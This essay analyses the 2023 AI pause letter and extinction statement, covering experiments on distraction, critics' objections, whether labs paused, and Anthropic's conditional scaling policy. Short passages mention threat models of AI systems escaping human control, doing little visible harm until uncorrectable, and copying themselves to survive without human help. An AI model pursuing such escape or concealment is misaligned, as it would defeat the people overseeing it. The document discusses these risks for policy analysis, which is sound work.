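*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants in February, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

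Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included all three ratings.

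If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows the estimated effects of the extinction headlines on those ratings. The adjusted P value shows how easily chance could produce a result that large, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
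|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates run against the hypothesis, although only one of those six is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

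The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results support, since Hoes and Gilardi report finding no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The headlines were also a fairly weak treatment, raising belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Five headlines read in one sitting may have much less effect than months of news coverage.

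A bigger limitation is that the rating scales did not make participants choose between risks. They could give both extinction and biased software the top score, but a foundation with ten million dollars can't give all of it to both. The participants were also ordinary internet users, while the critics were largely worried about editors, funders and regulators. Testing that worry would require comparing grant budgets, the agendas of legislative hearings and the staffing of regulators before and after the spring of 2023, and then separating the effect of the two texts from that of ChatGPT. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people mistake AI for something human, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention were diverted.

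Some defenders of the warnings have claimed more than this. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Other evidence suggests that extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to win public support for AI governance, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated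 and said they must not distract from immediate problems. The claim that extinction warnings distract individuals therefore looks weak, and there is little direct evidence for or against the claim that they distract institutions.

Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with the signatories. Techdirt reported in 2023 that Narayanan called the letter's worries "valid long-term concerns" but objected to how people used them. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised the pair's position as a challenge to the idea of AI as an existential threat. They now describe AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat it as a separate species.

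### Whether anyone could define or check a pause

Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute proposed counting training compute, which is a reasonable answer because rules often rely on crude measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan had a deeper objection to the threshold. They argued in AI Snake Oil that larger models were no longer the main source of new capabilities, which increasingly came from connecting existing models to other software. Models were also getting smaller. A four-gigabyte version of Meta's LLaMA could run on a 2020 laptop and was roughly in the class of GPT-3, from the generation before GPT-4. Because nobody could contain such models, they preferred to regulate particular uses through product safety and consumer protection law.

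This is a good argument against relying on a pause alone. It is less effective against the pause itself, because copying a small model onto a laptop is very different from training a model beyond GPT-4. The letter's drafters could consistently want a halt to the few largest training runs and consumer protection for everything else, and the letter also asked for liability and auditing.

The objection about verification is harder to answer. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) he called the proposal "a terrible idea". The letter did ask for oversight of large pools of computing power, which would have helped inspectors, but the institute expected that reform to take longer than six months. Its sponsors hoped to start building an inspection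 system during the pause, but verification would have required one from the first day.

### Whether rivals would catch up

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause "because it will simply benefit China". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) also reports that Schmidt thought people might be understating the dangers and feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released systems they didn't understand. He shared much of the letter's diagnosis, but he wanted the industry to meet quickly and agree on guardrails, and he expected any government response at that stage to be clumsy. The investor Daniel Petre made the same point more bluntly, asking in Fortune whether anyone really thought the Chinese or the Russians would stop.

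In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis made a commercial version of the objection. He observed that people thought OpenAI had the most powerful model, so a limit set at GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from advancing while other companies improved their own models. Many of those companies employed people who had signed the letter.

The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. Whether six months is too short depends on the size of the lead. If a leader stops for six months and a rival doesn't, a two-year lead shrinks to eighteen months, but a four-month lead disappears. Chinese developers seemed to be some way behind that spring. Baidu's chatbot, launched in March, disappointed investors so badly that the company lost $3 billion in market value, though a poor launch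 is only rough evidence of a technical gap. American rivals may well have been closer to OpenAI. Under the letter's terms, they could have caught up with OpenAI during the pause but not overtaken it, and OpenAI would still have lost a valuable lead.

The letter asked all key actors to stop together, which is not quite what Schmidt and Petre described. They were really arguing that a joint pause was impossible, and the institute gave no reason to think that Chinese companies would agree to one. The reply that nobody wins was unlikely to help much, because it works only if each competitor believes that the next model might be uncontrollable and that its rivals believe this too.

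### Yudkowsky's case for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little, and he didn't sign it because he thought it understated the danger. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an essay for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected those who had signed.

He thought humanity could in principle survive AI smarter than people, but only with "precision and preparation and new scientific insights", as Futurism quotes him, and probably only with systems built very differently from today's. Six months would not produce the missing science, so he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and the closure of the large computer clusters used for them. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* he wanted allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange"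 if enforcing the ban required it.

The institute could defend the pause as a political first step towards slower reforms, but Yudkowsky's criticism showed that the letter lacked a test for when training could resume. A halt that lasted until developers met the letter's own safety standard would have fitted the drafters' reasoning better.

His remedy is much harder to defend than his criticism. Risking nuclear war to stop a training run makes sense only to someone who thinks the run is very likely to be catastrophic, and most of the letter's early signatories were worried about other things. An indefinite ban also worsens the problems of verification and rivalry, because a competitor who cheats for ten years gains far more than one who cheats for six months.

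### LeCun and Ng's case against any pause

On 7 April 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng held an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". It drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. Both men agreed that AI had real problems, such as bias and the concentration of power, but denied that these or any others justified stopping research.

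In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but to leave research alone, arguing that people learn to make a technology safer through research. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for the region's later intellectual decline.

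He also thought human-level AI was too far off for useful safety work, which he compared to designing seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. In his view, language models had only a superficial grasp of the world and seemed intelligent because they were fluent. They trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person some 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day, while a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours. He saw no reason to expect future systems to want power. He said the urge to dominate is found in social species such as ours, and engineers could instead give machines objectives that make them obedient.

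Ng put more weight on the harm a pause would do. He argued that it would delay models better than GPT-4, which would help people in education and health care. Developers had already made models less toxic by training them to follow instructions, and he thought that spending more on safety research was a better response than stopping. He argued that a six-month delay would accomplish very little when reaching human-level AI might take fifty years. He also thought that an AI escaping human control would remain implausible for decades, "or maybe centuries".

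The Future of Life Institute had answered the point about timing a week earlier. Its staff saw no law of nature or technical barrier that ruled out human-level AI. They admitted that they and many others might be wrong about how soon it would come, but argued that the consequences would be profound if they were right. This is an argument for preparing under uncertainty, and LeCun's confident forecast defeats it only if the forecast is very reliable. His observations were about the language models of early 2023 and could not settle what later systems would do.

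The two sides disagree more fundamentally about whether to wait for evidence of harm. An audience member asked what would justify a pause, and LeCun answered that if a small trial revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product. Cars and aircraft became safer this way, but the method works only if early accidents are small enough for society to survive and learn from them. People who fear extinction think AI may not meet that condition, because a sufficiently capable system might do little visible harm until nobody could correct it. LeCun and Ng thought this scenario far-fetched, but the safety history of cars and aircraft can't show that they were right.

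LeCun's distinction between research and products also shields less AI work from regulation than he suggested. He said in the same discussion that OpenAI was now developing products, not doing research, and that whether to stop product development was a fair question. By his own account, then, regulators might have had reason to intervene in the training runs that the letter wanted to halt.

Ng soon became more tentative. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers about the extinction statement, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of human extinction. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, and planned to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. LeCun and Bengio still disagreed after many debates. Bengio (2024) described his friend's views on some of these questions as very different from his own.

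LeCun and Ng's public opposition probably affected research norms more than any single argument they made. Both had helped build the field, and LeCun held a senior post at a company that a general pause would have had to include. After their discussion, nobody could claim that leading AI researchers all expected one another to stop.

### A statement that asked nothing of its signatories

Most of these objections did not apply to the extinction statement because it proposed no practical measures, but critics attacked it for that omission. Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) called it a "brutal double irony" that the people warning of catastrophe were building the technology and also had the power to make it safe. An essay in Undark predicted that "mitigating" the risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories.

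Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. Otherwise, the danger was some way off, and other harms from AI deserved more urgent attention. Lazar and his co-authors thought most signatories did not believe the danger was so close.

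A signatory might think there is a modest chance of catastrophe within ten or twenty years and that governments need most of that time to prepare. This view is common, and the dilemma leaves it out. People insure their houses without expecting a fire soon. An executive could also reasonably say that closing one company would leave the race to the others, which is how the institute itself explained why laboratories kept going.

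That excuse applies only to a unilateral shutdown. Company heads could have promised to stop if their rivals did, accepted outside inspection, or named the conditions under which they would halt a training run. They could have done any of these without believing that the end was near. The statement contained no such promise, so critics are right that it required nothing of the companies. Hendrycks defended it by saying that a longer text would have lost signatures. That explains the omission, but it also implies that some signatories might have refused to promise more.

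Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises the movement behind extinction warnings, said readers would "never see these people" sign a similar document about present harms, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). This was unfair to some of the scientists, because Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter, which asked for watermarking and for liability when AI causes harm. The criticism fits the heads of the three leading laboratories better, since they had signed nothing comparable.

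### Marketing and the bid for favourable rules

Many critics suspected that the companies were using the warnings to advertise their products. They reasoned that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that businesses may want to buy it before their competitors do. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his argument when the statement appeared.

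In the same report, the writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested that AI companies might be doing what social media companies such as Facebook had done, which was to ask for regulation and then secure a role in writing it. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Lazar and his co-authors said more directly that the industry leaders had proposed regulations that would "further cement their power".

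These charges combine a claim about motive with a claim about effect. Neither proves the other, because a sincere warning could still help large companies and good laws could still result from a cynical one.

Evidence about executives' motives would include internal messages, lobbying records, whether they said the same things before they had anything to sell, and how they react to rules that would cost them money. The tech writer Robert Bateman pointed out in Salon that Altman had talked a few weeks earlier about leaving the European market because of proposed rules on disclosing training data. DAIR had demanded this kind of disclosure. A company that welcomes distant rules and resists immediate ones is behaving as the critics would predict, but an executive can sincerely fear extinction and also think a particular rule is badly drafted.

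Other evidence counts against a purely commercial motive. Many signatories were professors with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had left Google to speak freely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, adds that recent company communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage the companies' brands, which would be odd if the companies were trying to distract people from those harms. Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and the center did not immediately answer when the Los Angeles Times asked about its funding sources. Full accounts would help test his suspicion, but an undisclosed donor is not evidence of a company plot.

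Testing the claim about marketing effects requires sales and investment figures, which are difficult to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation of the boom: ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting acceleration made people more worried. The Zurich experiments provide a little support for the critics, because extinction headlines did make readers think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but believing that a product could cause a disaster is very different from wanting to buy it.

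Whether the warnings helped incumbents through regulation depends on the rules that followed. Suppose a government required every developer to pay a million dollars for a safety audit. A company spending a hundred million on a training run would barely notice, while a start-up with two million would probably close. If the same rule applied only to the largest training runs, the incumbents would pay nearly all of the cost. To prove regulatory capture, critics would need to show that companies lobbied for rules like the first, that legislators adopted them because of the warnings, and that smaller competitors suffered as a result. Critics could not have shown this in May 2023, since the rules did not yet exist. The charge also fits the pause letter poorly, because a halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt the leading laboratory most.

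## What developers did in the months after the letter

A laboratory that complied with the pause letter would have stopped its largest training run in late March 2023 and resumed no earlier than 22 September. No leading laboratory announced that it had stopped. The drafters wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, so the lack of any announcement shows that nobody complied with the letter as written. Whether the letter changed anyone's plans is harder to determine, because developers rarely disclose what they are training.

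### OpenAI and the wait for GPT-5

Sam Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video link to an event at MIT. He complained that the letter lacked technical nuance and denied that OpenAI was training GPT-5 or soon would be, but he was otherwise fairly friendly. Business Insider quotes him as agreeing with "parts of the thrust" and adding that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. That delay came after training, however, and the drafters wanted laboratories to pause before training. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out". Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar objection.

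A month later, on 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, where Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause for six months or longer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman replied that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. But he thought "the frame of the letter is wrong". He wanted audits, red teaming (in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and safety standards that a model must pass before training, "not a calendar clock pause". He asked whether laboratories that stopped for six months would then stop for another six. He expected OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and would need to pause, but said it had seen nothing yet that would stop it from training its next model.

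Altman told senators that OpenAI did not plan to train its next flagship model for six months. This was close to what the letter asked, but he refused to call it a pause. OpenAI could change this schedule at any time, and it had made no public promise that rivals and critics could hold it to.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-4 had come out about 33 months after GPT-3, before the letter was published, so the later gap was normal for OpenAI and not a sign that it was quietly complying.

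There were also technical reasons for the delay. *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (BigDATAwire, 2023) reports that Altman said at the MIT event that the industry was at the end of the era of "giant, giant models" and would improve them in other ways. One attempt to do so, an OpenAI model called Arrakis, failed that spring. The Information reported that OpenAI's engineers had begun work on it in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that the company had scrapped its launch by the middle of 2023 because it was less efficient than expected. If anything, OpenAI was under pressure to go faster. Success would have helped it show Microsoft, which was then negotiating a $10 billion deal with it, how fast it could produce new models, and *OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project* (Meyer, 2023) reports that the failure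 disappointed some Microsoft executives.

OpenAI also kept working on a successor to GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the company had been working on GPT-5 "from the moment GPT-4 came out" (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*). The project was code-named Orion. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), OpenAI started a training run in mid-2023 that also tested a new design for Orion. The run went slowly, which suggested that a larger one would take a very long time. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which Fortune (2025) described as the last of its models built mainly by adding size and data. The era of giant models therefore lasted somewhat longer than Altman had suggested at MIT.

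The mid-2023 run is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI began training a version of its next flagship model soon after he told the Senate that it had no plans to train GPT-5 before mid-November. He may have meant only the full-sized run, or the plan may have changed. The reports don't include a figure for the computation involved, so outsiders can't tell whether this run went beyond GPT-4. But if accurate, they show that OpenAI was still trying to build a more powerful model.

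### Google's Gemini

Google is the clearest case of a laboratory going against the letter's request. On 10 May, seven weeks after the letter's date, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the company's plans at its annual developer conference. In its summary of the event, Google (2023) said its next-generation model, Gemini, "is still in training" and was already showing abilities "not seen in prior models". The company had just merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, to build more capable systems.

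Google very likely did at least part of the training of Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini, during the six months of the proposed pause. The run in progress in May might have been for a smaller version, since Google planned to offer the model in several sizes and didn't disclose how large it was. But Google unveiled Ultra on 6 December. To avoid the pause period, it would have had to start after 22 September and then train, adjust and test its largest model in about eleven weeks, or to have finished before 22 March and left only smaller versions in training. Neither is plausible for a model that Pichai described in May as at an early stage.

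Whether Ultra counts as "more powerful than GPT-4" depends on the measure. The Future of Life Institute had proposed training compute, which neither company published, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Gemini Ultra at 5.0 × 10²⁵. The ratio is

5.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁵ ≈ 2.4.

Epoch AI labels both estimates "low-precision". It estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, and Gemini Ultra's partly from hardware details and partly from test scores. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for Gemini Ultra is too high by that much, the true figure is about 2.3 × 10²⁵, still slightly above GPT-4's. A larger error, or an underestimate for GPT-4,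 would reverse the order.

Other outside analysts thought the difference was larger. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball (2023) claimed in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would use five times GPT-4's compute. That was probably too high, because five times GPT-4's compute is just over 10²⁶ operations, and the first model Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ came out in February 2025. But both estimates put Gemini above GPT-4, so during the six months Google very likely trained a model that exceeded the letter's limit.

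Finnemore and Sikkink observe that those who break a norm tend to explain themselves, so the way Google announced Gemini is also evidence about norms. Google presented an unfinished training run as a selling point at one of its biggest events of the year. In its summary of the event, it didn't mention the letter or give a reason for continuing. Google said it would release Gemini only after fine-tuning and rigorous safety testing, but the letter's drafters wanted the safety case to come before training.

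Gemini also shows how hard it would have been to verify a pause, since an inspector who visited one site would have seen only part of the training run. DCD, a data-centre publication, reported that Google had trained Gemini Ultra at several sites and would not disclose how many. Google had trained earlier models at a single site.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

The other developers released models that year that were almost certainly smaller than GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta brought out Claude 2 and Llama 2 in July, and Musk's new company xAI followed with Grok-1 in November. None of the three appears on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is about half of its estimate for GPT-4. For Llama 2, Meta published the figures needed to check this. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from two trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb it needed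 about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations,

or one twenty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-4.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare GPT-4 with some of the next large models each company announced. The figures for Inflection AI, Meta and xAI are more reliable because they rest on published details or direct statements.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-4 |
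|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
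| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |

Gemini Ultra is the only model announced by the end of 2023 that clearly exceeds GPT-4 on these figures. The estimates for GPT-4 and its cheaper successor, GPT-4 Turbo, are too close to rank the two. The list covers only models that companies made public, so it could be missing an abandoned or secret training run.

Anthropic and Meta had not yet matched GPT-4, so the letter would have let them keep training models up to its level. They trained nothing larger in those months, but this is very weak evidence of whether they accepted the request, because they were still catching up. Spinellis had predicted that GPT-4's competitors would be able to catch up during a pause.

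xAI could not have broken the letter's terms either, because Musk announced the company only in July. But he spent part of the proposed pause setting up another competitor in the race that he had asked others to leave. Grok-3, which xAI announced in February 2025, used roughly 22 times GPT-4's compute and was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's data. The six months were long over by then, so Musk wasn't breaking the letter's central request. Its more lasting rule, about confidence in a system's safety, had no expiry date.

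### The institute's verdict in September

When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that the "arms race" between companies had, if anything, intensified. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the companies acknowledged massive risks and the possible need for a pause, yet were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". The institute published a list of questions about the companies' safeguards and asked journalists and lawmakers to put them to the firms.

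Aguirre's description fits Altman, who had told the Senate that he expected to need a pause some day but had not said what discovery would trigger it. Written safety policies meant to state such conditions did not begin to appear until that September.

The signatories who commented on the anniversary were divided. Bengio was pleased by the "groundswell of alarm" and by governments' new openness to discussion. Gary Marcus complained of much talk and many photo opportunities but too little action, and pointed out that no major technology company had committed to revealing what data it used for training. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded. Tegmark described a similar aim that month, and the letter had achieved both.

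By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre had concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had sped up and were investing heavily in infrastructure to train ever larger systems. He was not a neutral observer, having helped organise the letter, but Google's conduct supports his claim that no pause took place. The evidence that the letter itself made anyone speed up is much weaker, because ChatGPT's success had started the investment boom before the letter appeared.

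### Why no laboratory went first

The institute believed that laboratories would like a pause but feared losing ground. If so, whether each laboratory paused could have depended less on how much it wanted to than on what the others did. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of such situations, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

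Suppose five laboratories each have a threshold for pausing. The figures below are invented, because nobody knows what the real thresholds were.

| Laboratory | Threshold, case 1 | Threshold, case 2 | What happens in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Pauses first |
| B | 1 | 1 | Pauses once A has |
| C | 2 | 2 | Pauses once A and B have |
| D | 3 | 3 | Pauses once A, B and C have |
| E | 4 | 4 | Pauses last |

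In the first case nobody pauses, even though A and B each need only one other laboratory to go first. In the second, A is willing to start alone, and all five pause in turn. With these numbers, any one laboratory willing to start alone is enough to make all five pause. For example, if E had a threshold of 0 and A still had a threshold of 1, A and B would pause after E, followed by C and then D.

Five laboratories willing to stop training only under certain conditions would keep training until those conditions were met, so an outsider could not tell them from five that would never stop. The failure to pause in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that developers were indifferent to the danger. This agrees with Bicchieri's point that a norm can exist even when nobody follows it.

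The drafters hoped for a joint pause, which would sustain itself in the model. If all five laboratories in the first case stopped on the same day, each would see four others stopped, every threshold would be met, and none would want to restart. They could do this by agreement, without a volunteer to stop first, but someone would have to broker the agreement, and no laboratory or government did.

OpenAI was the obvious candidate to commit to a pause first. By Altman's account, it had no GPT-5 run planned until mid-November, so a public promise to wait until 22 September should have barely affected its plans, unless it wanted to keep the option of the test run it reportedly started that summer. The promise might have swayed a rival that needed little persuading to pause too. But rivals could also have ignored it, reasoning that OpenAI was giving up nothing because it had nothing to train.

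The threshold model also assumes that rivals know whether a laboratory has really stopped. That holds in a riot, where people can see who has joined, but laboratories can't see into one another's data centres. If laboratory A announces a pause and laboratory B doubts it, B's threshold isn't met and the sequence of pauses stops. A laboratory that expects others to cheat behaves as though its threshold were higher than it is.

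In the model, laboratories are also interchangeable. In 2023 a rival would have cared much more about whether OpenAI or Google had stopped than about whether a start-up years behind them had. In the second case above, if B is waiting for Google and A is a small company, A pauses alone. Each laboratory's real threshold probably depended more on which others paused than on how many, and several laboratories may have needed Meta or a Chinese company to be among them.

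Some developers' decisions about pausing may not have depended on what their rivals did. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI would pause if it found something it didn't understand. If he meant it, he would have paused over evidence of danger, and a pause by every other laboratory would not have persuaded him. But he was also concerned about competition. Asked at the same hearing about the perils of a new regulatory agency, he named the risk of slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

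The Senate hearing probably made any laboratory less likely to pause first. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was not realistic. He told the senators that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he would rather hold back the release of systems to a hundred million people than their training. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that adversaries were moving ahead. These remarks gave laboratories less reason to expect that others would pause. Bicchieri calls this kind of belief an empirical expectation, and a norm of pausing would have needed it.

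### Signing in May while training continued

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement on 30 May, twenty days after Google said Gemini was in training and two weeks after Altman told the Senate he saw no reason not to train a new model. There is no sign that any of the three companies cancelled or delayed a training run as a result. Google later launched Gemini, and OpenAI reportedly began its test run for Orion around this time.

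None of the three broke his word, since the statement did not commit them to anything. But their conduct shows that acknowledging the danger had little effect on their decisions about training. An executive could believe that AI might cause human extinction but that the next model would not, and Altman had said roughly this at the hearing. By that reasoning, each new training run can go ahead because the danger always lies in some later model.

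Before May, each of the three laboratory heads could wonder whether his rivals took extinction seriously. By signing the statement, all three said publicly that they did. This gave each more reason to think the others would welcome restraint, and might have made an agreement to slow down easier to propose. In the threshold model, however, a laboratory waits for others to stop, and the signatures gave no reason to think that anyone was holding back.

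After the extinction-risk statement, critics could quote the companies' own leaders against them. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that the firms had admitted the danger in "joint statements" and elsewhere, but had not paused. Before the statement, a company could answer such criticism by saying that the danger was imaginary, as LeCun did. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei gave up that answer by signing, and would have to explain why continuing development was compatible with the statement.

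Before he signed the extinction-risk statement, Altman argued in the Senate that models should have to pass safety standards before training, and he opposed a fixed waiting period. His position resembles the pause letter's call for independent review before training. It suggests that he accepted some expectation of restraint, though a different one from the letter's and with no date or danger level attached. This placed no burden on OpenAI in 2023, because the company would decide when a danger was serious enough to stop for.

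## Promises to stop under stated conditions, and the pauses of 2026

The six-month pause the letter called for would have ended on 22 September 2023. Three days earlier, Anthropic promised in writing to stop training its models if they became dangerous before it had the right safeguards. This was closer to what Altman had asked for in the Senate, where he favored safety standards over a pause of fixed length. Other developers published similar policies over the next two years. Anthropic withdrew its central promise in February 2026, but by the end of the year both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back training to work on safety.

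### How a conditional pause works

In a conditional pause commitment, a developer names a capability it considers dangerous, a test for it, and the safeguard a model with that capability would need. If a model passes the test before the safeguard is ready, the developer stops work until it is.

Anthropic (2023) followed this pattern in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company modelled it loosely on the American government's biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with a set of precautions. Anthropic put chess programs at ASL-1 and its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were still too unreliable for these to matter much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic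 misuse, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

To test for self-copying, Anthropic listed tasks that a model would need to master to gather resources and keep itself running. A model that succeeded at half of them overall would count as ASL-3. Anthropic could then continue training it only with security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's parameters and even a government would have to spend heavily to do so. Releasing the model had further conditions, including that expert testers attack it and find no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic expected these requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

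The letter had required laboratories to know how powerful a model would be before they trained it. Anthropic planned to test during training instead, each time effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations, so a company can't avoid a test by training more efficiently. Anthropic also wanted the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold buffer. If a model shows no warning signs at 1 unit of effective compute, the dangerous ability should not appear before 6 units, and the next test comes at 4. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because nobody could yet predict with confidence how large it should be.

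The table compares the two kinds of halt.

| | Pause letter | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | Every laboratory | Anthropic |
| What starts the halt | The letter's publication | A model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training or release of more capable models |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | Until the safeguards are ready |
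| Who decides when it ends | Nobody named | Anthropic |

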